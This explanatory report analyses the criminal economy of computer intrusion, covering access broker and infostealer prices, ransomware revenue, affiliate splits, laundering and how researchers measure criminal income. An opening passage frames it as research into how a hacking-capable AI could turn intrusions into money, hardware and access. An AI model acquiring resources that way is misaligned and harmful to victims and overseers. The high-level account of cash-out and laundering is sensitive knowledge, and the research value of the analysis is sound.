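# Turning computer intrusion skill into money, computing power and access

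## How a break-in becomes money, computing power or further access

Computer intrusion means taking control of a computer, network or online account without the owner's permission. An intruder who does this for gain must then convert that control into money, computing power or further access that they can use freely. This conversion requires different skills from the break-in and often other people, such as negotiators, resellers, launderers and holders of bank accounts. It is therefore unclear whether skill at intrusion gives an intruder resources they can use for any purpose, or only a foothold that others must help exploit.

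This matters to AI safety researchers because a system skilled only at hacking could be more dangerous than its narrow skill suggests. If hacking brings in money, hardware and access, the system or whoever directs it can use them to acquire the abilities it lacks.

### From entry to spending

An intruder first gets in by exploiting a software flaw, tricking an employee, or logging in with a password stolen by an infostealer, which is malicious software that copies passwords and login sessions from an infected computer. Some intruders instead pay an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into organisations and sells the access to others. The intruder then has to find something of value, such as files that a company cannot work without, a bank login or a cryptocurrency wallet. Next, the intruder either transfers money out of the victim's account or threatens the victim until the victim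 pays.

The next step after the transfer is cash-out, which turns stolen value into money the thief can spend and the victim cannot take back. It usually involves laundering, which means moving criminal money to hide its origin. TRM Labs' *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* describes laundering more as the repeat business of brokers, escrow services and settlement hubs than as a single event. Spending the money comes last and has its own obstacles, because banks, exchanges and cloud firms ask customers for proof of identity (known as know-your-customer checks).

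Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment, and the term now often covers threats to publish stolen files as well. *Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) describes the usual sequence. An affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with a ransomware group's tools and shares the ransom with the group, infects an organisation. The victim typically hires a professional negotiator, who bargains with the attackers and, if the victim decides to pay, buys the cryptocurrency and sends it. The group's operators then divide the money with the affiliate. The victim's own contractor therefore does the awkward job of moving a large sum out of the banking system and into bitcoin, and the criminals receive a payment that no bank can reverse.

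A thief with a stolen password gets no such help, and prices in this trade are low. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) reports prices from criminal marketplaces. Renting an infostealer cost $125 to $200 a month. Access to an infected computer had a median asking price of $5 on Genesis Market, which the FBI seized in 2023, and single online accounts on another market had a median asking price of $7. The average computer on Genesis came with logins for 48 services, but each additional service added only about five cents to the price. Buyers have to find out which accounts still work and how to get money out of them.

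Access to companies costs more, but it too sells for much less than attackers eventually make from it. Chainalysis' *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* reports that initial access brokers received at least $14 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, while ransoms came to about $820 million. The ratio between these figures is not a profit margin, because brokers also sell to each other and to buyers with no interest in ransom, and many ransomware attacks start without a broker. Still, the size of the gap suggests that most of the value comes from what attackers do after the break-in.

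### How money, computing power and access exchange for one another

Money is the easiest of the three to exchange for the others. It keeps its value while its owner decides how to use it, and the owner can buy access at the prices just given or rent computing power from any cloud firm whose identity checks they can pass.

Access is the hardest to exchange, because turning it into money takes every later step of the chain. Nurmi and colleagues call compromised computers and accounts perishable goods, which sellers must sell before they lose value. Access readily leads to more access, since one stolen mailbox or reused password may open other accounts, but an intruder can accumulate a great deal of it without making any money.

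An intruder who controls a machine can use its processor immediately, without a negotiator or launderer, and can link many such machines into a botnet, a network of hijacked computers controlled by one operator. One way to make money from that power is cryptojacking, which means mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers without permission. But processor time can't be stored, and the supply ends when the owner notices, so computing power is worth most to an intruder who already has a use for it.

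### What an intruder can expect to earn

A single identity holds the steps together:

*expected net income = victims × probability of payment × mean payment × share kept × (1 − laundering cost) − cost of access, tools and staff − expected loss to police*

In extortion, the probability of payment is the payment rate, meaning the share of victims who pay. In theft, it is the chance that a transfer goes through and isn't reversed. The share kept is what remains after partners take their cut. LockBit, a large ransomware group, advertised 80% for its affiliates, and Cable and colleagues found the payments they traced largely consistent with that. Laundering cost is the fraction lost to fees, bad exchange rates and middlemen who steal. The expected loss to police is the chance of arrest or seizure multiplied by the resulting loss. When the intruder uses stolen computing power directly, the rent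 saved counts as the payment and the laundering cost is zero.

DeadBolt, ransomware that attacks network storage devices, earned little per infection because few victims paid. Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, estimated that about 0.7% of infections led to a payment. The 34 payments they could see through internet scans came to about $63,000, or roughly $1,850 each. An infected device was therefore worth about $13 to DeadBolt's operators before costs, regardless of how skilled the intrusion was. An operator who already keeps 80% of the payments after sharing and laundering them could increase income by at most a quarter by keeping everything. If every infection led to a payment, instead of 0.7% of them, income would be more than 140 times as high.

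The operators could also infect more devices. If the other factors stayed fixed, ten times the victims would mean ten times the income, but in practice the factors depend on one another. If the available launderers can handle $1 million a month, a gang that steals $10 million will pay more and more for laundering until the extra thefts earn almost nothing. The scarcest step in the chain, its bottleneck, limits how much the whole chain can earn. In bank fraud, the bottleneck may be the supply of money mules (people who receive stolen money in their own accounts and pass it on, knowingly or not) rather than the supply of stolen passwords.

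The identity needs the mean payment because a total is a count multiplied by a mean. The median would understate the total because a few very large ransoms make up much of it. Cable and colleagues identified 1,013 addresses that had received $917 million in likely ransoms, with a mean of $905,000 and a median of $254,000 per address. Multiplying the count by the median would give about $257 million, nearly three quarters less than the total they found.

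Medians also depend heavily on which small payments a source captures. For 2024, Chainalysis puts the median ransom at $12,738. *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, puts it at $155,257, about twelve times as high, although the two sources' totals differ by less than a fifth. The mean describes the whole trade, or an intruder with many victims, but an affiliate with three victims a year will usually earn much less than the mean implies and occasionally far more.

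### How researchers measure criminal income

Much of the best evidence is on-chain, meaning it is recorded on a public cryptocurrency ledger, where outsiders can measure it. Researchers start with addresses that criminals have given to victims, add other addresses that seem to have the same owner, then total the deposits and convert them into dollars. They most often find these other addresses by assuming that all the addresses funding a single transaction belong to one person, since the spender needs the private key to each.

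This method can badly undercount or overcount a group's revenue. Gomez and colleagues found that the typical criminal group in their data had only one known starting address, and that the shared-owner assumption uncovered no further addresses for 40% of groups. They had a rare chance to check the method on DeadBolt, whose operators released each victim's decryption key on the ledger after payment. By following those releases, they found $2.47 million in revenue, 39 times what the internet scans had revealed. The method overcounts when a starting address belongs to a customer's wallet at an exchange. The exchange holds the keys for all its customers, so the shared-owner assumption can include thousands or even millions of unrelated people.

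On-chain totals are therefore a lower bound only when the tracer is cautious. The commercial firms are mostly cautious, and *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) reports that they count only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy. Their totals rise as they identify more addresses. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* raised the estimate for all illicit cryptocurrency received in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, and TRM Labs' figure for 2023 went from $34.8 billion to over $58 billion, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. These totals measure flows into addresses that the firms class as illicit, a much wider category than thieves' takings, and no on-chain figure subtracts the criminals' expenses.

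The revisions also distort comparisons between years. Chainalysis reported that ransoms fell by 8% in 2025, but it compared its first count for 2025, $820 million, with a revised count for 2024, $892 million. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, so the first counts barely changed.

Bank reports cover payments that begin in the ordinary financial system. US financial institutions must report suspicious transactions, and FinCEN based its ransomware figures on 7,395 such reports. These reports omit transactions that no bank noticed or reported, so the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026) presumes that they understate the problem. They can also overstate it, because FinCEN warns that they may include attempted payments, transfers between accounts and legal activity by the same customer. FinCEN's analysis gives two totals for 2013 through 2021,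 about $2.4 billion from 3,075 reports and about $1.56 billion from 3,038, which suggests that the total depends heavily on how analysts clean and date the filings.

Leaked and seized records come closest to a criminal's own accounts. In *Know Your Cybercriminal*, Campobasso and Allodi (2023) rate estimates from such records among the most accurate, though the records mostly describe markets that no longer exist, sometimes because the leak destroyed them. A leak also gives the exposed group too much weight in the data. Cable and colleagues traced 41% of known payments to ransomware groups back to wallets that probably belonged to a single negotiator's operation. Excluding payments identified through the Conti gang's leaked chats lowered the share to 28%.

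Victim surveys are the least reliable source for total losses. Florêncio and Herley (2011) point out in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* that losses are so concentrated that a representative sample of people does not give a representative sample of losses. They found surveys in which one or two answers supplied most of the estimate. If one respondent in 2,000 wrongly reports losing $40,000, the average rises by $20 and the estimate for a country of 50 million adults rises by $1 billion, and nobody can report a negative loss to cancel the error.

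Asking prices on criminal forums are easy to misread. In 2009 Herley and Florêncio argued in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* that the chat-room markets of the time were "lemon markets", where buyers cannot tell good wares from bad and cheating is widespread. A low price in such a market may mean that the goods are worthless or that the seller cannot cash them out. Many listed goods also go unsold. Campobasso and Allodi monitored a Russian market that removed each stolen profile once it sold, and counted 1,193 sales among 11,357 advertised profiles. They estimated the market's revenue at $540,000 to $715,000 over 161 days, a small sum for one of the main suppliers of its kind.

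### Harm done and income earned

None of these methods measures the damage that intruders cause, which can be far larger than their income. According to Chainalysis, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) in economic damage. That is about three times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. The casino company MGM Resorts refused to pay its attackers a ransom and put its losses at more than $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*.

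When a bank reverses a fraudulent transfer in time, the customer also gets the money back and the thief gets nothing. A figure for "cybercrime losses" therefore cannot replace criminal income in the identity above, and criminal income can be low even when a hospital or factory has lost its systems. Payment rates, partners' cuts and laundering costs do not limit an intruder who wants only to do damage, because that intruder does not need to cash out.

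## Selling access, stolen data and software flaws

The quickest way to make money from a break-in is to sell the access. The seller needs no ransom negotiator and no bank account to receive stolen funds. The buyer takes on the remaining steps and the risk that they fail, so pays only a small part of what the access might eventually bring in. The price therefore roughly reflects what criminals think a break-in is worth before anyone has exploited it.

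### What brokers and log sellers offer

Initial access brokers sell ways into organisations' networks, such as working logins. Their best-known customers are ransomware affiliates, and the price depends mostly on how much the access allows. Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm that supplied Chainalysis with its price data, says that buyers still pay a premium for access that the seller has tested and that gives control over a company's whole network. Much of the cheap access lets the buyer do little once inside.

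Infostealer operators sell logs, each a record of what the malware copied from one computer. *Tracking What Works* (2026) analysed 53,896 logs from the summer of 2025, supplied by the monitoring company Flare. They included details of the machine, the browser history and a list of the victim's files. Nurmi and colleagues also found passwords, payment card numbers, cryptocurrency wallets and browser cookies in the logs they studied. Cookies can hold a session in which the victim has already logged in, so a buyer who copies the session may not face a second login check such as a code sent by phone. Genesis Market gave its customers a browser made for this purpose.

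Some sellers give logs away. Nurmi and colleagues found that malware operators posted large collections online for free, and they suggest that the operators wanted to advertise, or to hide their own use of the data among that of other thieves. *DarkGram* (2024), a study of criminal channels on the messaging service Telegram, examined 71 automated accounts that handed out stolen logins. Of these, 31 took payments and 34 required users to follow other channels before receiving the logins.

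### What a stolen computer sells for

Nurmi and colleagues followed stolen data through three stages of the trade. They first gathered 245 collections of infostealer logs from 2019 and 2020, covering 1.8 million victims of 14 malware networks. They then recorded the asking prices of about 480,000 infected computers on Genesis Market between April 2019 and May 2022. Finally, they copied 33,896 pages from Database Market, which sold individual accounts. Sellers there could lay out their advertisements as they liked, so the team took prices from only 599 pages that it had checked by hand.

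To show that these stages belong to one supply chain, the team looked for victims with unusual browsing habits. It found 2,116 computers on Genesis whose owners used at least five websites that no other victim there used, and 106 of them (5%) also appeared in the logs. The true overlap must be larger, because the method misses victims with ordinary habits.

On Genesis, 91% of asking prices fell between $1 and $20, and the best-fitting line was:

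*price in dollars = 6.26 + 0.05 × number of compromised services*

A computer with 48 services, the average, would cost about $8.66. At the median prices of $5 for a computer and $7 for an account, a buyer who resold one account would make a profit. If buyers could easily resell all 48 accounts, competition would push the price of a computer far above $5, so most of the accounts must be worthless or too much trouble to check and sell. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap between the price of a computer and the value of its accounts, because sellers advertise only the accounts they think are worth selling. Even the advertised accounts were cheap. One advertisement offered a credit card account with $9,500 of unused credit for $30, about 0.3% of that credit.

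Campobasso and Allodi, who could see sales as well as asking prices on the Russian market they studied, found that 58% of sales happened within a day of listing and almost none after the sixth day. This pattern implies that roughly four in five of the stolen profiles in their sample never sold. North American profiles made up 12% of the stock but 35% of sales, while European ones made up 62% of the stock and 44% of sales. Buyers cared about how rich the victim's country was, but surprisingly little about how many accounts came with the profile.

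This conflicts with the Genesis data, in which Nurmi and colleagues found no effect of country on price. One study modelled asking prices and the other purchases, but that explains only part of the difference, because the average North American profile was also listed for more on the Russian market, at $34 against $20 for a European one. It contained about seven more stolen logins, which would add only 35 cents at the Genesis rate. The two markets probably set prices differently. The purchases are better evidence of what buyers value, and they suggest that a login is worth roughly what its owner has to lose, though the model of purchases explained only about 28% of the variation in what sold.

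### Why brokers earn so little of the ransom

Chainalysis traced roughly $14 million to initial access brokers in 2025, equal to about 1.7% of the $820 million it traced in ransoms. One plausible explanation is that access is plentiful, so most of the value goes to people who can do the later steps. Another is that brokers earn much more than anyone can see.

Prices support the first reading. According to Darkweb IQ, the average price of access to a victim fell 69%, from $1,427 in the first quarter of 2023 to $439 in the first quarter of 2026. The firm blames automation, AI-assisted tools and the spread of infostealer logs for an "oversupply" of poor access. If break-ins were the bottleneck in ransomware, buyers would have bid the price up as attacks increased. But more poor access on the market also lowers the average, even if the price of good access hasn't changed, and Darkweb IQ says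 good access remains expensive. The data therefore show that ordinary access has become cheaper, but not that control of a large company's network has.

The second reading also has some support, since Chainalysis expects its total for brokers to grow. SANS, a security training organisation, estimates payments to brokers at around $1 million in 2020. Some of the growth since then may come from better tracing.

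Private sales at ordinary prices seem too small to close the gap. Darkweb IQ's monthly counts of privately offered access total 8,873 offers for 2025. If every offer had sold at that year's average asking price, which SANS puts at about $671, brokers would have earned about $6 million, less than half of what Chainalysis traced. For brokers' income to reach a tenth of ransoms, those offers would have had to sell for more than $9,000 on average. Darkweb IQ surely misses some offers, but it would have to miss most of the trade, or the most expensive part of it, for private sales to close the gap.

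Some brokers take a share of the ransom, so the most expensive part of this trade may have no list price. In March 2026 a US court sentenced Aleksei Volkov, a 26-year-old from St. Petersburg, to 81 months in prison. He sold access to cybercriminals, including the Yanluowang ransomware group, and received part of the money when victims paid, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Russian Citizen Sentenced to Prison for Hacking into U.S. Companies*. He charged $1,000 in advance and generally 15% to 20% of the ransom, according to Hollingworth (2025), *Russian initial access broker pleads guilty to hacking charges in US court*. Two victims paid about $1.5 million between them, and Volkov's share was more than $256,000, according to The Record's *Russian hacker to plead guilty to aiding Yanluowang ransomware group* (2025).

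These terms ease the "lemon market" problem, in which buyers cannot judge the goods, because a seller can show confidence in the goods by agreeing to wait for payment. Volkov earned far more this way than he would have by selling at the average price. His income averages about $37,000 per attack over the seven that Hollingworth mentions, or $11,000 or less over the dozens that the U.S. Department of Justice cites. Some of that money was probably for other work, since The Record reports that he also helped pressure victims by flooding their systems with traffic.

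If brokers had taken 15% to 20% of every ransom in 2025, they would have earned between $123 million and $164 million, or one dollar for every five to seven dollars of ransom. That is close to a ceiling at those rates, since many attacks involve no broker. An outside observer would also count a broker's share of a ransom as the gang's income. The ratio of 58 to one therefore understates what brokers earn, perhaps by a lot. Even at the ceiling, though, at least four fifths of the ransom money goes to people who come in after the break-in.

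Chainalysis reports that ransom payments rise above normal in the 30 days after unusually large payments to access brokers, and it treats broker income as an early warning of attacks. But the rise begins almost immediately, and an attacker who has just bought access usually needs time to use it and negotiate a ransom. The pattern would look much the same if gangs bought more access in the weeks when ransoms were coming in.

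### Open entry and falling returns

Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that stealing passwords is a bad business because anyone can join it. It takes little training or money, and thieves can work from anywhere, so newcomers keep arriving as long as thieves earn more than they could in other work.

The argument is easy to write down. Let *R* be the total that all thieves take in a year, *N* the number of thieves and *w* what a typical thief could earn doing something else. The average thief earns *R/N*, and entry stops when:

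*R/N = w*

If $10 million a year is available and other work pays $20,000 a year, the trade grows to 500 thieves, when none of them earns more than in other work. The available money, *R*, also shrinks as theft increases, because browser makers add warnings, banks improve fraud detection and service providers take down malicious sites faster. If these defences cut *R* to $6 million, the trade supports only 300 thieves. No individual thief has a reason to hold back, because all of them share the losses from better defences. Florêncio and Herley compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which everyone overuses a resource that nobody owns.

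A new trick gives a thief only a brief advantage, because other thieves copy what works. Buyers are not loyal to sellers and no court will enforce a deal, so honest sellers have trouble charging more than cheats.

Florêncio and Herley point out that sellers offered stolen bank logins for 5% of the account balance or less, leaving at least 95% to whoever could empty the account. They think no thief would give up so much if emptying accounts were easy. But the buyer does not collect the other 95% either, because banks stop or reverse many transfers and the buyer must find money mules. A low price would make sense if most attempts fail. The figures are also asking prices, and Florêncio and Herley stress that nobody had published an observation of a completed sale. Campobasso and Allodi later filled part of that gap. On the market they studied, the profiles that sold went for about $26 on average.

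The open-entry argument predicts the fall in Darkweb IQ's prices, but worse goods could also explain some or all of it. The argument is weakest where communities restrict entry. *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* (2023) studied 23 criminal communities. Its researchers needed an invitation to join one, paid a fee to register with two others and had to show knowledge of penetration testing (authorised break-ins that test security) to enter a fourth. The fourth also asked about their motives, but accepted generic answers about commercial opportunities. Barriers like these deter idle or unskilled applicants more than determined ones.

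Closed communities may matter more for building trust than for keeping people out. *Where is Dmitry going?* (2024) examined about 1.1 million messages from 543 mostly Russian-speaking Telegram groups and channels, and found few of the mechanisms that help strangers trust each other on criminal forums. It suggests that Telegram is probably a poor place to sell new malware or other advanced goods to unfamiliar customers. If so, cheap logins can move to open channels while the valuable trade stays where members know one another's reputations, and prices in the open channels will be a poor guide to that trade.

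Rare skill is the more important exception. The equation describes the typical thief, and what that thief could earn elsewhere determines when newcomers stop entering. Someone who can break into networks that others can't will keep earning more, because newcomers don't compete for the same victims. A secret method has the same effect until others learn it.

### Software flaws, sold illegally and legally

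A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and it is the clearest case of a method that rivals cannot copy. Chainalysis reports that in 2025 the extortion group Cl0p used a zero-day in Oracle's E-Business Suite, a package that companies use to run their operations, in a campaign that hit hundreds of organisations. The advantage is temporary because each use gives the maker and its customers a chance to discover the flaw and fix it, so the owner must choose between using it widely and keeping it secret.

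Openly visible criminal markets for software flaws are small, and their prices are low. *Cream Skimming the Underground* (2023) collected prices for hacking tools mentioned on open forums and found a median of $100 and a maximum of $4,400. On a Russian market that admits only people already active in related communities, the median price of an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) was $2,000 and the maximum was $8,000. The study attributes the difference to more mature goods on the closed market. Restricted entry probably also helps sellers keep prices up, but the data can't separate the two effects.

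Legal buyers pay much larger sums. Many software companies run bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws so that the company can fix them. HackerOne, which runs these programmes for other firms, reported paying $81 million over the year to mid-2025, nearly six times what Chainalysis traced to access brokers in 2025. Apple announced in October 2025 that it would double its top reward to $2 million, for attacks as sophisticated as those of commercial spyware. Private firms also buy flaws to supply governments. In 2024 one of them, Crowdfense, advertised $5 million to $7 million for a way to break into an iPhone.

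The two sets of prices are for different goods. An exploit sold on a forum may work only on computers that have not been updated, while the million-dollar prices are for attacks on current phones that very few people can build. Even so, only the legal route pays under a contract into a bank account, with nothing to launder and no risk of arrest. For someone with rare skill who is willing to give their identity, finding flaws can be a better business than breaking into companies. It also turns that skill directly into money, limited mainly by what buyers will pay.

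Open entry can harm this market too. Curl is a free data-transfer tool built into a huge number of products, and its small team of maintainers must read every report. By 2025 anyone could ask a chatbot to write a convincing description of a flaw that did not exist. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that the share of reports describing real vulnerabilities had dropped from more than 15% to below 5%, and the project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026. The newcomers had overused the maintainers' time. A flood of false reports also costs honest finders money, because their good reports may wait longer to be read or no longer earn a reward.

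### Access that leads to more access

An intruder may do better by using stolen access to gain more access than by selling it. Reused passwords are the simplest way to do this. Nurmi and colleagues found that 13% of infostealer victims used a single password for everything and that half had no more than eight passwords. They estimate that a typical user creates a new password for only every third service. A password stolen from a games site can therefore open the victim's email, which can often be used to reset the passwords of other accounts.

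Infostealers also give thieves access to companies, because people store work logins on infected computers. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* (2026) reports that infostealer logs now include accounts at many large companies. According to Chainalysis, thieves widely used the infostealer Lumma for financial fraud, and the logins it stole also supplied access brokers and later ransomware attacks. A log that cost a few dollars may therefore contain a login that leads to a very expensive break-in. Such logins are hard to find among tens of thousands of logs, so a buyer who can sort them cheaply could make more from the same logs than the people who stole them.

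An intruder who breaks into a software supplier can often reach thousands of its customers, because they accept its updates automatically. In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian foreign intelligence had hidden code in updates to Orion, a network-management product from the American firm SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the updates. The White House later counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies that the intruders had gone on to exploit, less than 1% of those customers. Exploiting many more might have attracted attention.

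The Orion intruders did not need to sell anything. A spy agency wants the information itself, such as a ministry's mail or a company's designs, and its government funds the work, so it needs neither a paying victim nor a launderer. Selling access would bring in a little money, but a careless buyer might alert the victim to the intrusion. An agency may also buy what it needs from the criminal economy. According to Chainalysis, data leaked in 2025 showed that Iranian state-linked groups, including one that researchers call Charming Kitten, relied on commercial hosting and proxy services (which hide where traffic comes from) and on compromised computers. This made their traffic harder to distinguish from that of ordinary thieves.

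## Ransomware and extortion over stolen files

Nobody but the victim wants most stolen files, so extortionists sell them back. A hospital's appointment records, for example, would fetch almost nothing on a criminal market, but the hospital can't work without them. The price depends on what the loss would cost the victim, so an intruder can earn money from a network that holds no bank logins, wallets or trade secrets.

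Another advantage of extortion is that victims pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse the payment. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the ransomware payments in the bank reports that FinCEN analysed for 2022 to 2024, but investigators can follow bitcoin payments on its public ledger. *Inside LockBit* (Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues, 2025) found that some affiliates in LockBit's negotiation chats offered a discount of around 20% to victims who paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides its users' transactions. An affiliate who gives up a fifth of a ransom to avoid bitcoin presumably expects to lose at least that much to laundering or the risk of tracing.

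### Selling a key and selling a promise

Attackers can charge a victim for the key to files they have encrypted, or for a promise not to publish files they have copied. Many gangs do both, because a company with good backups may not need the key but may still fear publication.

Victims can test a decryption key before they pay for it, and Castaño and colleagues found that free trial decryptions were a regular part of LockBit's negotiations. Victims have no way to verify that a gang has deleted every copy of their stolen files, and they seem less willing to pay for that promise. Coveware, a firm that handles ransomware cases and negotiates for victims, puts the payment rate for cases that involved only data theft at 15% in the second quarter of 2026 in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). The rate for all its cases was 19%, according to an interview with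 a Coveware specialist in ASCII.jp's *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). If half of the cases involved theft alone, the rate for the rest would have been about 23%. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) calls encryption the more effective way to pressure victims and predicts that gangs may return to it.

Attackers still have a good reason to skip encryption. Researchers at Nord Security told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that stealing data is faster and simpler, so one group can attack many victims at once. If the average payment is the same, a gang paid by 15% of its victims earns as much as one paid by 23% when it attacks about 50% more victims.

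The group Akira mostly attacks mid-sized companies. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) describes a campaign in the summer of 2025 in which Akira used one vulnerability to attack a record number of victims. Its demands were generally lower than other gangs', and more of its victims paid.

### How operators and affiliates split the ransom

Ransomware operators supply the software and run the websites where gangs negotiate with victims and publish stolen files. Affiliates carry out the attacks and usually handle the negotiation. Nord Security puts the affiliate's usual share of the ransom at 70% to 80%.

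The 2025 LockBit leak shows how the group's operators and affiliates split ransoms. An intruder broke into LockBit's control panel and published its database, which covered 18 December 2024 to 29 April 2025. Castaño and colleagues traced bitcoin payments to addresses in the negotiation chats. In 16 of 19 cases, a single transaction sent 19% to 20% of the ransom to an address in the operators' own list, often almost as soon as it arrived. Other groups were less consistent. Cable and colleagues found that affiliates' shares at NetWalker ranged from 50% to 95%. Across all groups, affiliates tended to keep a larger share of larger ransoms.

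The Gentlemen, one of the two most active groups in the third quarter of 2026, offers affiliates 90% of each ransom. According to Nord Security, its founder appears to have led one of the best crews at a rival group, Qilin, until he fell out with the group over an unpaid cut. He took the dispute to a criminal forum and lost, then started his own group and used the higher share to draw his former colleagues away. On the same ransom, an affiliate earns an eighth more with a 90% share than with an 80% share, and over a quarter more than with a 70% share.

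This competition suggests that capable affiliates are scarcer than ransomware. Operators have many rivals. The security company Check Point counted 117 groups that claimed at least one victim in the third quarter of 2026, up from 91 in the previous quarter, according to Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*. The ten most active groups claimed 49% of the victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. Affiliates can also take their victims with them when they leave. In one of the leaked chats, a victim that thought the rival group RansomHub had attacked it learned that it would negotiate with LockBit, because the affiliate had switched groups and brought the stolen data.

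### What the revenue figures count

Chainalysis traced about $820 million in ransoms in 2025, 8% less than its revised figure of $892 million for 2024. Claimed attacks rose 50%. The firm says the share of ransoms paid "potentially" fell to a record low of 28%, while the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556.

Chainalysis' estimates of ransom income, as listed by Cable and colleagues, rose from $220 million in 2019 to $905 million in 2020 and $983 million in 2021, fell to $567 million in 2022, and reached $1.1 billion in 2023.

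The 28% payment rate is a rough estimate. Chainalysis links it to rising claims and flat payments, and the claims come from leak sites, where gangs name victims and publish their files. Some gangs invent attacks, repost old victims or copy names from other gangs' sites, which makes the payment rate look lower than it is. Chainalysis' rate for 2024 was 63.8%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The rate fell by more than half in one year, which is so steep that changes in the claims probably explain some of the drop.

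If the rates are right and refer to claimed victims, the number of payments fell by about a third in 2025. Total income fell by only 8%, so the mean payment must have risen by about 40%. The median rose to nearly five times its earlier level, which suggests many of the missing payments were small. Small victims may have stopped paying, or Chainalysis may have traced fewer of their payments.

FinCEN's figures cover a different set of payments, those that financial firms report. FinCEN counted 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023, then 1,476 incidents and about $734 million in 2024. It gives a total of more than $2.1 billion for 2022 through 2024, although its yearly figures add up to about $2.45 billion. Only 176 of its 7,395 reports concerned victims who did not pay, so the figures show how much victims pay but not how many refuse.

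Ransomware groups earn unevenly. ALPHV/BlackCat received about $395 million in 353 incidents, while Phobos received only about $13 million in 202. The ten highest-earning of 267 kinds of ransomware took about $1.5 billion, most of the total.

Ransomware groups' leak sites mostly list victims who have not paid. Check Point counted 2,830 victims on them in the third quarter of 2026, the highest quarterly total on record. The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 attacks in the same quarter, and victims had confirmed only 247 of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*. The group DeadLock listed most of its victims in a single batch in July, and many of those attacks seem to have been old.

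Surveys find that far more victims pay. *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Sophos, found that 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid the ransom. Among large firms in the survey, just over half of those with encrypted data paid, and the median payment was $1.54 million, according to Help Net Security's *Enterprise ransom demands nearly double with median hitting $2 million* (2026). These surveys leave out attacks that stopped before encryption, whereas Coveware's clients include many victims of data theft alone.

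Public statements give the lowest payment rates. DCOD (2026) reports that the tracking service Ransomnews collected more than 9,500 incidents from January 2018 to August 2026 and found 1,748 in which the victim's decision became public. Of those victims, 244 (14%) had paid, and the rate for the first eight months of 2026 was just under 9%. Companies have good reason to announce that they refused, but usually keep quiet if they paid. Ransomnews found no publicly known payments to the Medusa group, but FinCEN's bank reports for 2022 to 2024 contain 120 Medusa incidents worth about $23.5 million.

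| Source | Whom it counts | Share that paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Payments traced on public ledgers, set against claimed attacks | 28% | $59,556 |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its own clients | 19% | $150,000 |
| FinCEN, 2024 | Incidents that financial firms reported | Nearly all, by design | $155,257 |
| Help Net Security on Sophos, 2026 | Surveyed large firms with encrypted data | Just over half | $1.54 million |
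| DCOD on Ransomnews, 2018 to August 2026 | Victims whose decision became public | 14% | $250,000 |

Coveware's figures are the most useful for estimating an intruder's expected income, because the payment rate and the payment amounts come from the same victims. However, they leave out victims who never hire a negotiator. A small firm that restores its files and ignores the ransom note may never contact Coveware, so the true payment rate per attack is probably lower.

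### What one victim is worth

In the second quarter of 2026, 19% of Coveware's clients paid and the mean payment was $1,880,612. The expected ransom per victim was therefore:

*0.19 × $1,880,612 ≈ $357,000*

An affiliate who gives the operators 20% keeps about $286,000 before laundering and other costs. This looks like a very high return on the few hundred dollars that access to an ordinary company costs.

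But very few victims pay close to that amount. The percentages Coveware gives for its clients' industries and sizes all match whole numbers of cases out of 99, so the quarter's figures probably describe about 99 victims, of whom about 19 paid. Nineteen payments with that mean total about $35.7 million. The median was $150,000, so the ten smallest payments totaled at most $1.5 million. The other nine must have totaled at least $34.2 million, or 96% of the money, an average of at least $3.8 million each.

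Coveware attributes the jump in the mean payment to a few unusually large payments, and says a key cause was Silent Ransom's campaign against prominent law firms. The group's members phone employees and pretend to be IT staff, and some have walked into law offices and asked to use a computer. They then threaten to publish clients' confidential records. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) forecasts that the campaign will affect most of the 100 leading American law firms. This forecast warrants some caution because Coveware admits it is using fear to get lawyers' attention.

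The mean has moved much more than the median over the past year, and in one quarter it lost touch with the typical payment altogether:

| Quarter | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $377,000 | $140,000 | 2.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $592,000 | $325,000 | 1.8 |
| First quarter of 2026 | $681,000 | $300,000 | 2.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1,881,000 | $150,000 | 12.5 |
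| Third quarter of 2026 | Just over $1 million | $400,000 | 2.6 |

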